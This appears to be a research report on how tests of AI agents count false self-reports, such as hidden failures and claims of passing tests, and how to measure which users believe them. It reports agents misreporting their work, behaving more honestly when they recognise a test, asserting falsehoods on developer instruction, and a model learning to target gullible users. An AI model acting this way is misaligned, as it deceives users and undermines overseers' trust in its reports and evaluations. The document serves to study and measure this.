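
None of the tests in the table measures whether a person believed a false self-report.

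| Test | What it counts | Who plays the user | What the graders judge | Results split by user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Hidden failures | Nobody after the first request | Final reply | No |
| Olieslagers and colleagues | False or unsourced claims | A language model | State of the simulated world, then the agent's steps | No |
| Shapira and colleagues | Nothing; it describes cases | AI researchers | Agents' messages and the state of the system | No |
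| OpenAI, coding and search tests | Misleading final replies | Nobody; the tasks are preset | Final reply | No |
| OpenAI, replay of staff tasks | Many kinds of bad behaviour, including deception | Past messages from staff | Reasoning and final turn | No |

In research on honesty, "belief" usually refers to the model's beliefs rather than the user's. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), for example, separates the accuracy of a model's beliefs from its willingness to contradict them under pressure. It found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

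OpenAI's test of factual errors represents ordinary users better, because it uses ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged a mistake. But like the collections of complaints about agents, it leaves out the mistakes that users believed.

A different weakness of the staff-task replay is that its severity ratings do not depend on who received the report. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given Codex, its coding agent, and had GPT-6 Astra produce a new final turn for each. An AI monitor then rated any bad behaviour from 0 to 4. OpenAI counts overstated success as mostly low in severity, and reserves level 3 for behaviour that a reasonable user would "likely not anticipate and strongly object to". An engineer who can rerun a test may find a false "all tests pass" a minor annoyance, but someone who is about to put the program online and cannot read the log might object much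 more strongly.

Companies can test separately for different groups of users. OpenAI has six tests of how GPT-6 Astra treats users under 18, covering subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance. They measure whether its replies are suitable for teenagers, not whether it tells them the truth about its own actions. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on factual errors in several languages, but it covers facts about the world rather than the model's account of its own work.

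### Is the measured rate wrong for novices?

Most of these tests probably produce false reports more often than ordinary use does, because experts designed them to. OpenAI chose its coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and warns that the rates are not expected to match those in real use. In Guo and colleagues' benchmark, something went wrong in every task. The rate in ordinary use also depends on how often that happens:

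false reports per task = share of tasks that hit an obstacle × share of those in which the agent hides it

If 5% of a user's tasks hit an obstacle and the agent hides 60% of those obstacles, it will make 3 false reports per 100 tasks. Quoting the benchmark's 60% would overstate the risk per task twentyfold. Including false reports on tasks that went smoothly would raise the estimate of 3 somewhat.

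But novices may run into more obstacles than experts. They may ask for something the agent can't do, forget to attach a file or fail to connect an email account. If 15% of a novice's tasks hit an obstacle, the same agent would make 9 false reports per 100 tasks, three times as many as in the last example, even if it treated both users the same way. There is little evidence on how large the difference is. O'Brien and colleagues found that in about 4% of the programming chats they searched, users had assumed the chatbot had an ability it lacked, but the researchers could not separate novices from experts.

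The wording of a request also matters. Guo and colleagues changed their prompts in several ways and retested three of the more deceptive models.

| Change to the prompt | Hidden failures before | Hidden failures after |
|---|---|---|
| Removed the required answer format | 90% | 58% |
| Removed the follow-up task after a download | 81% | 69% |
| Told the agent not to guess and to report problems | 75% | 35% |

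These figures are averages for the three models. A required format might be one choice from a list or an answer that another program can read. Novices are probably less likely than programmers to require a format, and they tend to give agents smaller jobs, so their prompts might lead to fewer false reports. But they may not know to tell an agent to report problems. The researchers wrote or edited all of these prompts, so the results show that wording matters but not whether novices' wording makes agents more or less honest.

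The company that builds a product can affect the product's honesty more than the user's wording does. In slides on the same benchmark, Guo and colleagues report that giving an agent a dedicated tool for reporting failure reduced hidden failures from 92.5% to 25% when the agent could not open a file, but only from 97.5% to 87.5% when it had no download tool. OpenAI ran its own deception tests without the standard instructions its apps use to discourage deception, so people using those apps may receive fewer false reports than the tests suggest.

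Another company's app may lack such instructions, or have worse ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often complies when a developer instructs it to assert something false. An app's users normally can't see the developer's instructions. This puts novices at a disadvantage if they mostly use ready-made apps while experts write their own instructions, although experts use ready-made apps too.

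Tests can also make a model look more honest than it is. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs that it had recognised a test in 9.6% of the replayed staff tasks, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model for deception, found such signs in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning setting. It concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence about how well the model would behave. If the model is more honest when it recognises a test, real users will receive more false reports than the tests suggest. But this would affect experts as well as novices, unless one group's requests look more like a test.

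The choice of tasks is a more specific reason to worry about novices, because the companies' most relevant tests concern coding, a failed search and summaries of code. Training that makes a model honest in one situation may not work in another. Guo and colleagues note that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 specifically against deception. GPT-5 never hid the problem when a document did not exist, but hid it 72.5% of the time when it had no download tool. A company could likewise fix false claims about tests but miss false claims about cancelled subscriptions. Olieslagers and colleagues' consumer errands help fill this gap, but eight tasks are too few to show whether agents are less honest about errands than about code.

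A model might also respond differently to the same request from different people, as models did in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' experiment and Williams and colleagues' simulation. No known study has shown that current models do this when reporting on their work, but if they did, an average over experts' prompts would not show it.

### Is the rate the wrong thing to measure?

Even a test that measures the rate of false reports exactly for every group doesn't measure how many of them people believe, so an agent with a lower rate can still mislead some users more often. Suppose two agents each do 100 tasks for an expert and 100 for a novice. Agent A gives each person 10 false reports about emails, and each believes 5. Agent B gives each person 8 false reports about test results, of which the expert believes 2 and the novice believes 6. Agent B has the lower rate and misleads the expert less often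 than Agent A does, but it misleads the novice more often.

This can happen only when the two rates are fairly close. If Agent B made 2 false reports, the novice could believe at most 2. In the search test, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was about 49 times GPT-6 Astra's. If the same were true in ordinary use, users who had believed more than about 2% of Sol's false replies would believe fewer false replies after switching to Astra, even if they believed every one it gave. The experiments on people suggest that they believe far more than 2%.

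Reducing the number of false reports an agent makes helps most the users who are most likely to believe them. Suppose novices believe 90% of false reports and experts believe 45%. If an agent's false reports fall from 20 to 2 per 100 tasks, the number a novice believes falls from 18 to 1.8, and the number an expert believes falls from 9 to 0.9. The novice is still twice as likely to be misled, but believes 16.2 fewer false reports per 100 tasks, compared with 8.1 fewer for the expert. A company could therefore do a lot to protect novices by reducing the overall rate, even without knowing which users are most likely to believe false reports.

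This could fail if the improvement covers only the situations in the tests, or if people respond to a more honest agent by checking it less and giving it more important work, so that each remaining false report does more damage. Less checking alone could not cancel out a very large improvement, for the reason given above, but giving an agent ten times as many tasks could cancel out a tenfold improvement.

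Skilled people can miss false claims too. In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, programmers rejected only 49% of the faulty assertions. An evaluation that counts only false statements leaves out the harm to skilled people as well as novices, so it may understate the harm to novices no more than the harm to anyone else. This is most likely for claims that neither group can check.

Experts may even believe more false reports in total than novices, because they use agents more. If an expert believes half of her agent's false reports and a novice believes 90%, the expert will be misled more often once she delegates more than 1.8 times as many tasks as the novice. Her tasks may also be longer, as Anthropic's data on Claude Code suggest. Reports on longer tasks may contain more claims, which gives the agent more opportunities to say something false even if each claim is just as likely to be true.

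That difference in use may not last. In September 2026, OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that work in the background and can follow up by text message or email. OpenAI tested the underlying model for deception in coding tasks with different time limits and found very low rates under every limit. That is reassuring about longer-running agents, but someone who uses a dot to deal with a landlord will mostly receive reports that have nothing to do with code.

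### When a test would understate or overstate the harm

Both questions can be combined in one rough calculation. Suppose that someone reads a test's rate as the risk in ordinary use and assumes that everybody catches as many false reports as experts do. Then, for novices,

true number believed ÷ assumed number believed = (novices' real rate of false reports ÷ tested rate) × (share novices believe ÷ share experts believe)

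The test understates how many false reports novices believe if the result is above 1, and overstates it if the result is below 1. The table's rates of false reports are invented, but its ratios for belief come from two earlier experiments. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners missed 83% of hidden defects and advanced programmers missed 43%, a ratio of 1.93. In Chen and colleagues' study, online participants accepted about 80% of wrong advice and tutors accepted 70%, a ratio of 1.14.

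| Situation | Real rate ÷ tested rate | Novices' belief ÷ experts' belief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test provokes false reports, and obstacles are rare in real use | 0.05 | 1.93 | 0.1 |
| The test matches real use, and skill gives little protection | 1 | 1.14 | 1.1 |
| Novices receive twice as many false reports as the test suggests, and the reports take skill to check | 2 | 1.93 | 3.9 |

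Depending on the situation, the same kind of evaluation could overstate the number of believed false reports tenfold or understate it almost fourfold. The calculation leaves out the harm each one causes, which may also be greater for novices if they discover the problem later than experts would or can't repair the damage.

Tests designed to provoke false reports, such as Guo and colleagues' benchmark and OpenAI's search test, are closest to the first row. Their results, taken literally, probably overstate the number of false reports a novice believes. The tests are more useful for comparing models, and a large difference between two models will probably hold for novices too if the tests cover the kinds of tasks novices give to models.

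OpenAI's replay of staff tasks is more likely to understate the harm. It starts from ordinary work, so its rates are closer to those in real use, but the users were employees of an AI company. In the replay, 13.62% of GPT-6 Astra's tasks received flags at the two lowest severity levels, which include overstated success along with other bad behaviour. An engineer at OpenAI may catch many of the overstatements by running the code. Someone with no technical training might believe most of them, but the percentage of flagged tasks would be the same.

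## How to test for differences between groups of users

A three-part study could show which users an agent misleads most. Researchers would first compare the reports each group receives with the execution records, then test how well each group tells true reports from false ones. Finally, they would combine these results with how much each group uses agents and how much harm believing a false report causes. No known study has done all of this, but several have attempted parts of it.

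### Counting the false reports each group receives

The nearest precedent for the first part is *Lost in Simulation*. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited about 40 people in each of several groups from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person wrote to the same agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, to try to complete four customer-service tasks, such as returning an order. A task counted as a success only if the shop's database ended up exactly right and the agent had told the customer everything the task required.

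Among Americans, the agent succeeded less often for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) than for white speakers of Standard American English.

| Age | Success, Standard American English | Success, AAVE | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 8.2 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 12.3 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 18.7 |
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.2 |

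The overall gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The oldest AAVE group had only 22 people, so its figure is less certain than the others.

Seshadri and colleagues measured whether agents completed tasks, not whether they reported the results honestly. But an agent can falsely claim success whenever it fails a task, so AAVE speakers may also have received more false reports. Researchers could check this by comparing what the agent told each customer with what it had done to the database.

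A study of false reports could use the same method with a wider range of tasks and languages. Participants should write their own prompts, preferably from a picture or short video showing the task, because people who read a written instruction may just copy its wording. The researchers would run each prompt several times, since an agent doesn't always behave the same way, and compare each claim in the reports with the execution record. Giving everyone the same tasks would make the groups comparable. Participants could also bring a few errands of their own, which would show what each group asks agents to do in everyday use.

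If one group receives more false reports, its members may be leaving out information, or the agent may be reacting to how they write. Seshadri and colleagues attributed 62.2% of 45 failed conversations with real people to the user alone and 24.5% to the agent alone. To separate the two explanations, researchers could rewrite each prompt in standard English without adding information, then run it again. If false reports became rarer, the agent was probably reacting to the group's writing style.

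### Comparing languages

Government AI safety institutes have run the same tests in many languages. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages to see whether the agents would commit fraud or leak private information. Human annotators also judged whether each agent's reasoning, actions and final message were consistent. An agent that carried out a harmful request but said it had refused would fail this check.

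The three agreed in at least 84% of tasks. This is probably the closest existing figure to a rate of false self-reports across languages, but an agent whose private reasoning contradicted its actions would also fail, even if its final message was true.

A study of false reports would have the same translation problem that the institutes had. They had to translate parts of the agents' tools as well as the tasks, and sometimes a tool failed because a name was changed in one but not in the other. Guo and colleagues found that agents often hide tool failures from users. A translation error could therefore make an agent look less honest in Telugu than in English, although it would have behaved the same way in English with a broken tool.

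A correctly translated prompt may still be a bad test. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier exercise in ten languages that tested, among other things, whether chatbots would help with crimes. One task concerned copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team that assessed the Cantonese answers pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada, so the request was no longer improper there, as it was meant to be. Prompts from native speakers would avoid some of these problems, but the tasks would then differ slightly between languages, and researchers would have to check that they were equally hard.

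### Detectors that work better in some languages

A study with thousands of reports would need software to find the false ones. Yang and colleagues' detector does this for coding reports, and an AI model could be used to check reports on other tasks. But a detector that misses more false reports in one language than in another will create a false difference between groups or hide a real one.

Both joint exercises suggest that this is likely. In Vij and colleagues' tests, the AI judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but on 5% or less in four of the ten languages. Judging agents was harder, and Seah and colleagues' two AI judges disagreed with humans in 15–36% and 23–41% of cases, depending on the language. They did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin they were too strict. These judges had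 to decide whether behaviour was safe, which is often a matter of opinion. A detector with the execution record might do better at deciding whether an agent ran a test, because that is a matter of fact.

Suppose that 8% of reports are false in both English and Telugu, but the detector is worse at Telugu. The figures are invented.

| | English | Telugu |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that are false | 8% | 8% |
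| False reports the detector catches | 90% | 60% |
| True reports it flags by mistake | 2% | 2% |
| All reports it flags | 9.0% | 6.6% |

Telugu speakers seem to receive fewer false reports, when they really receive just as many. Researchers who know the detector's error rates can correct for this:

real rate = (share flagged − share of true reports flagged) ÷ (share of false reports caught − share of true reports flagged)

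For Telugu, this gives (6.6% − 2%) ÷ (60% − 2%), or about 8%. To measure the error rates, people have to label a random sample of reports in each language without seeing the detector's results. The samples have to be large, because if 8% of reports are false, it takes about 1,250 reports to get 100 false ones.

Polite wording could also mislead a detector. Vij and colleagues found that chatbots tended to avoid direct refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi. If agents are equally indirect about their failures, a detector that looks for the equivalent of "I couldn't do it" may class an honest but tactful report as false. A human reader might also miss the admission and be misled by a true report.

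### Measuring who believes the reports

In the second part, people from each group would read true and false reports and decide what to do about them. The reports should come in matched pairs. For example, two reports that an agent emailed a landlord could be worded identically, but only one of the two test mailboxes would contain the email. Participants could then do better than chance only by checking for the email. Other pairs could differ in a detail that a careful reader might notice, such as a number of tests that doesn't fit the project.

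Participants need a mailbox, folder or log that they can open. The researchers would record whether each participant opened it, for how long, what they decided and how confident they were. A participant can respond to a false report in four ways, which call for different remedies.

| Response to a false report | What it suggests | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts without checking | She had no suspicion, or checking seemed too much trouble | A visible warning sign or an easier check |
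| Checks, then accepts | She looked in the wrong place or didn't understand the evidence | A clearer record |
| Checks, then rejects | The check worked | Nothing, unless it took too long |
| Rejects without checking | She noticed something wrong, or distrusts all reports | Compare with how she treats true reports |

Researchers could also randomly vary how hard it is to check the AI's claims, so that some participants can open the right record with one click and others have to search for it. This would show how much the effort of checking matters to each group.

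Asking "Do you believe this report?" could make participants suspicious of reports they would otherwise have accepted. It would be better to let them carry on with the task, for instance by telling the landlord's office to expect an email the agent claims to have sent, and to ask about individual claims only at the end. Too many false reports would also make participants suspicious. If one report in five is false, the experiment will be closer to ordinary use than if half are, but each participant will provide less information about false reports. Each participant's response to the first false report is especially useful, because they haven't yet caught the agent making a false claim.

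Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) give similar advice in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, where they review ways of measuring overreliance. They argue that counting how often people switch to an AI's answer doesn't suit chatbots, because a chatbot's replies can be partly right and its influence builds up over a conversation. They recommend planting errors, tracking whether people verify what they read, comparing how often people rely on output with how often it is correct, and following up later to see what happened. Following up would suit false self-reports because someone may discover only weeks later that an agent never cancelled her subscription.

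### What NIST's field tests found

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has compared users' opinions of AI with those of trained annotators. In the pilot of its ARIA programme, five organisations submitted seven applications for testing (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). Field testers used them to plan a trip, plan a meal or read about a television series without learning how it ended. The testers then answered questions, including whether they trusted the application and how likely they were to cook the recommended meal.

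*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports results for three of the applications, with a total of 19 field testers. The researchers highlight the meal planner, whose risk annotators scored at 6.30 out of 10 and field testers at 2.03. One explanation they offer is that users missed problems the annotators saw. But the annotators' score came from a few scripted prompts, not from the field testers' conversations. Detailed results from NIST (2025) allow a fairer comparison, because annotators also scored the field tests.

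| Application | Overall risk: annotators | Overall risk: users | Broke the task's main rule: annotators | Broke the task's main rule: users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 3.06 | 1.67 | 3.42 | 3.33 |
| Television guide | 3.58 | 5.00 | 3.26 | 0.00 |
| Meal planner | 3.56 | 2.03 | 2.50 | 3.33 |

The meal planner's gap shrinks from more than four points to about one and a half. Users gave the television guide a worse overall score than the annotators did, so they were not always easier to please. The two groups also answered partly different questions, so small gaps may mean little.

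The last two columns are more informative because they concern nearly the same question, such as whether the television guide had revealed a spoiler. Annotators found some spoilers, but the users' score was zero, possibly because people who haven't seen a series can't tell which details give the plot away, just as someone who can't read a log can't tell that a test never ran. However, NIST used medians for some field-test scores, and a median can be zero even if a minority of users noticed spoilers.

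The ARIA field tests did not examine applications' claims about their own actions, and 19 people are too few to divide into groups. But a public body can collect users' and annotators' judgements of the same conversations, as ARIA did. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning similar evaluations, which other organisations could use to design tests that include questions about false self-reports.

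### Calculating the harm

The third part combines the results. Suppose the first two parts produced the following invented figures.

| | Experts | Novices | Novices ÷ experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a false report | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| False reports believed | 30% | 70% | 2.3 |
| Tasks that end in a believed falsehood | 1.5% | 5.6% | 3.7 |

Researchers who looked only at the agent's reports would conclude that novices were 1.6 times as badly off as experts. Once belief is included, the figure is 3.7. The expected harm to one user is then

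harm = number of tasks × share that end in a believed falsehood × cost of each believed falsehood

Suppose a novice gives an agent 20 tasks a month.

| Expert's tasks per month | Falsehoods the expert believes | Falsehoods the novice believes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.30 | 1.12 |
| 75 | 1.13 | 1.12 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 1.12 |

If each false claim a user believes does the same harm, the ranking reverses when the expert hands over about 3.7 times as many tasks as the novice, or 75 to her 20. But a novice may take longer to discover and repair the damage. If she loses two hours to each false claim she believes and the expert loses one, the expert would need to hand over about 150 tasks to lose as much time.

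An expert who is safer on each task can still suffer more harm in a month by doing more tasks. The monthly figure is more useful for deciding whom to compensate or support, while the figure per task is more useful for deciding whether to trust an agent with a particular job. A regulator would also multiply the monthly harm per person by the number of people in each group. If novices greatly outnumbered experts, novices might suffer most of the harm even if each expert suffered more.

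Multiplying the average rates of false reports and belief can give too low a total if agents lie most about the tasks where users are easiest to deceive. Suppose half of a novice's tasks are emails and half are calendar entries. The agent makes false reports about 12% of the emails, and she believes 90% of those reports. It makes false reports about 4% of the calendar entries, and she believes half of those. Multiplying the simple averages, 8% and 70%, gives 5.6%, but the correct total is 6.4% because most of the false reports are about emails. Researchers should therefore do the calculation for each type of task and then add up the results.

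Researchers should also count the needless checks users make when they doubt true reports. An expert who rejects 20% of true reports will make about 19 needless checks for every 100 tasks, while believing 1.5 false reports.

### How many people to test

The number of people needed depends mostly on the size of the difference. With one judgement from each person, the usual formula is

people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

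p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group that believe a false report. Using 7.85 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power) and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists.

| Difference to detect | Needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 30% and 70% believe a false report | 21 people |
| 50% and 60% believe a false report | 385 people |
| 5% and 8% of reports are false | 1,057 reports |

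A small pilot would detect a gap in belief as large as the one in the invented example. Establishing the difference in how often the agent makes false reports would take more than a thousand reports per group, but running an agent again costs much less than recruiting another person.

Researchers can recruit fewer people if each judges several false reports. However, someone who believes one false report is likely to believe the next, so four judgements from one person provide less information than one each from four people. Suppose each participant sees 20 reports, of which four are false, and the correlation between a participant's judgements of the false reports is 0.3. The study then needs 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 times as many judgements as it would if each person judged one false report, or 183 people per group instead of 385.

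By the same formula, 160 independent tasks per group are enough to detect a difference of about 16 percentage points. Seshadri and colleagues had about that many tasks in most of their groups, but tasks from the same person aren't fully independent. They found no significant difference between countries, where success rates among participants under 35 ranged from 41.0% to 49.2%, but their study was too small to show that the countries' success rates were equal.

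A study needs far more people to test whether the gap between two groups varies than to test whether the gap exists. For example, it would need about 770 people in each of four groups to detect that the gap between novices and experts is ten points wider in Japanese than in English. Testing every combination of age, language, literacy and task would also produce false alarms. Even if there were no real differences, one in 20 comparisons would be expected to look significant at the 5% level. Researchers should therefore choose a few main comparisons before they see the results.

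### Separating age from AI literacy

Researchers could measure AI literacy with a test rather than self-ratings, then recruit equal numbers of people with high and low literacy in each age group. They could measure technical skill separately. If older and younger people with high literacy were equally good at spotting an AI's false claims about its own actions, age itself would probably matter little.

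A sample that over-represents some groups doesn't resemble the population, so its averages need correcting. Suppose older people believe 50% of an AI's false reports if they have used chatbots and 70% if they haven't. A sample with equal numbers of both would average 60%. But if only 12% of older people had used chatbots, the average for all older people would be about 68%.

Whether to adjust for literacy depends on the purpose. A charity deciding whether its older clients need help should use the unadjusted figure, because they will believe the false reports whether the cause is age or inexperience. Someone choosing a remedy needs to know the cause. Researchers can't assign people an age, but they can give a random half of each age group a short lesson on how agents misreport their work and where to find the record of what an agent did. If the gap between old and young is smaller among people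 who had the lesson than among those who didn't, lack of knowledge explains part of it.

### Questions that change their meaning

People can give the same answer to a survey question and mean different things. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking how often someone has seen content made with AI. A person who knows little about AI may answer "rarely" because she doesn't recognise such content, while someone who knows more may answer "often" after seeing the same things. A question about how often an agent has lied would have the same problem, since people can't report the lies they believed.

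Confidence ratings are hard to compare across languages. "Fairly confident" may be a stronger statement in one language than its nearest equivalent in another, and people in some countries may avoid the ends of a scale. If Japanese participants rated their confidence at 3 out of 5 and Americans at 4, the gap could reflect the wording or how they use the scale rather than how confident they are. Comparing what people do, such as whether they accept a report or open a log, would be safer. Researchers can still use confidence ratings within a language to see whether people are less confident when they are wrong. Testing some bilingual people in both languages, as Rathi and colleagues did, would also help.

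### Why simulated users are not enough

Language models can simulate users quickly and cheaply, but they differ from real users in ways that matter for these tests. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators deal with the same customer-service agent in 165 tasks. The researchers scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely its behaviour and ratings matched those of real people. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of real people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating users.

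The simulators were too cooperative, giving the agent all the information it needed at the start and tending to try something else when it made a mistake instead of objecting. They also rated it too highly. Simulated users would therefore run into fewer of the problems that lead to false reports, and their reactions would be a poor guide to whether a real person would challenge one. In a joint test by Korea and Singapore, some simulated users misled the agents, according to BABL AI's *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage*.

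Simulated users also represent some groups worse than others. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, an AI agent's success rate with simulated users differed from its rate with real people by an average of 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Telling a model to act like a 75-year-old novice wouldn't solve this, because the results would show only how the model portrays such people.

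Simulations can still help researchers prepare. Hazra and colleagues use simulated participants to find questions that people might misread, but collect the actual answers from real people. In an experiment on false reports, simulated participants might reveal that an instruction was ambiguous or that a mailbox didn't open.

### Consent and debriefing

Participants can't give fully informed consent without spoiling the experiment, because someone who knows that four of the 20 reports are false will look for them. The researchers could truthfully tell everyone beforehand that the agent may make mistakes, including about its own work, and that they will explain the full purpose afterwards. An ethics committee would have to decide whether this is enough. All the emails, bookings and payments should be simulated, so that believing a false report can't harm the participant.

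Seshadri and colleagues told participants about the procedure in advance, let them leave at any time without penalty and paid the same rate in every country. A study of false reports would need a more careful debriefing, because participants who left still believing that a chatbot can alert its maker to an emergency would be worse off for having taken part. The researchers should show each participant which reports were false and how to check them, confirm that she understands, and let her withdraw her data. They should also tell her that experts believe false reports too, since she may feel foolish.

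Some claims are too distressing to test casually. For example, falsely telling a participant that an agent has reported her to the police might frighten her, even if she learns the truth ten minutes later.

### Cost, stereotyping and misuse

The belief experiment needn't be very expensive, although one objection to testing each group separately is the cost, especially when companies release new models every few months. Paying 183 people in each of four groups $15 for an hour would cost about $11,000. Finding older people who rarely go online, building the imitation mailboxes and translating everything would cost more. A company could also start with a small pilot, which would be enough to reveal a gap as large as 40 percentage points.

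Researchers wouldn't have to repeat everything for each new model. They could give the participants' saved prompts to the next model, though this works properly only for the opening message, because later messages were replies to the old model. They would need to repeat the experiment on belief mainly when agents started to write their reports differently or users learned more about them.

A stronger form of the objection is that companies would do more good by spending the money on making agents honest with everyone. If a company has an obvious way to reduce false reports, it should probably do that first. But it would still need to test several groups to find out whether all of them had benefited.

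The results could also encourage stereotypes. If a study found that people over 65 believed more false reports, companies might treat every older user as gullible, even a retired programmer who reads the logs. They might simplify her reports or refuse her requests, as Claude Opus did with users who appeared less educated in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' experiment. Researchers can reduce this risk by reporting how much the groups overlap and by using knowledge and skill, rather than age, wherever those explain the difference. Companies can also give every user the same remedy, such as a link from each claim to the evidence for it. They would still need to find out whether the link helps older novices, but they wouldn't have to identify which of their users are old.

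The most serious objection to this testing is that fraudsters could use a list of which false claims best fool which groups, as could companies that would rather have satisfied customers than informed ones. Researchers could publish the rates for each group but withhold the most convincing examples, along with individual data that someone could use to train a model to recognise gullible users. This wouldn't remove the risk, but fraudsters can already learn who is easy to fool by trying, and in Williams and colleagues' simulation a model learned to target susceptible users from their ratings alone. Companies that collect such ratings may therefore already have the data to exploit these users, while the people trying to protect them have no comparable measurements.
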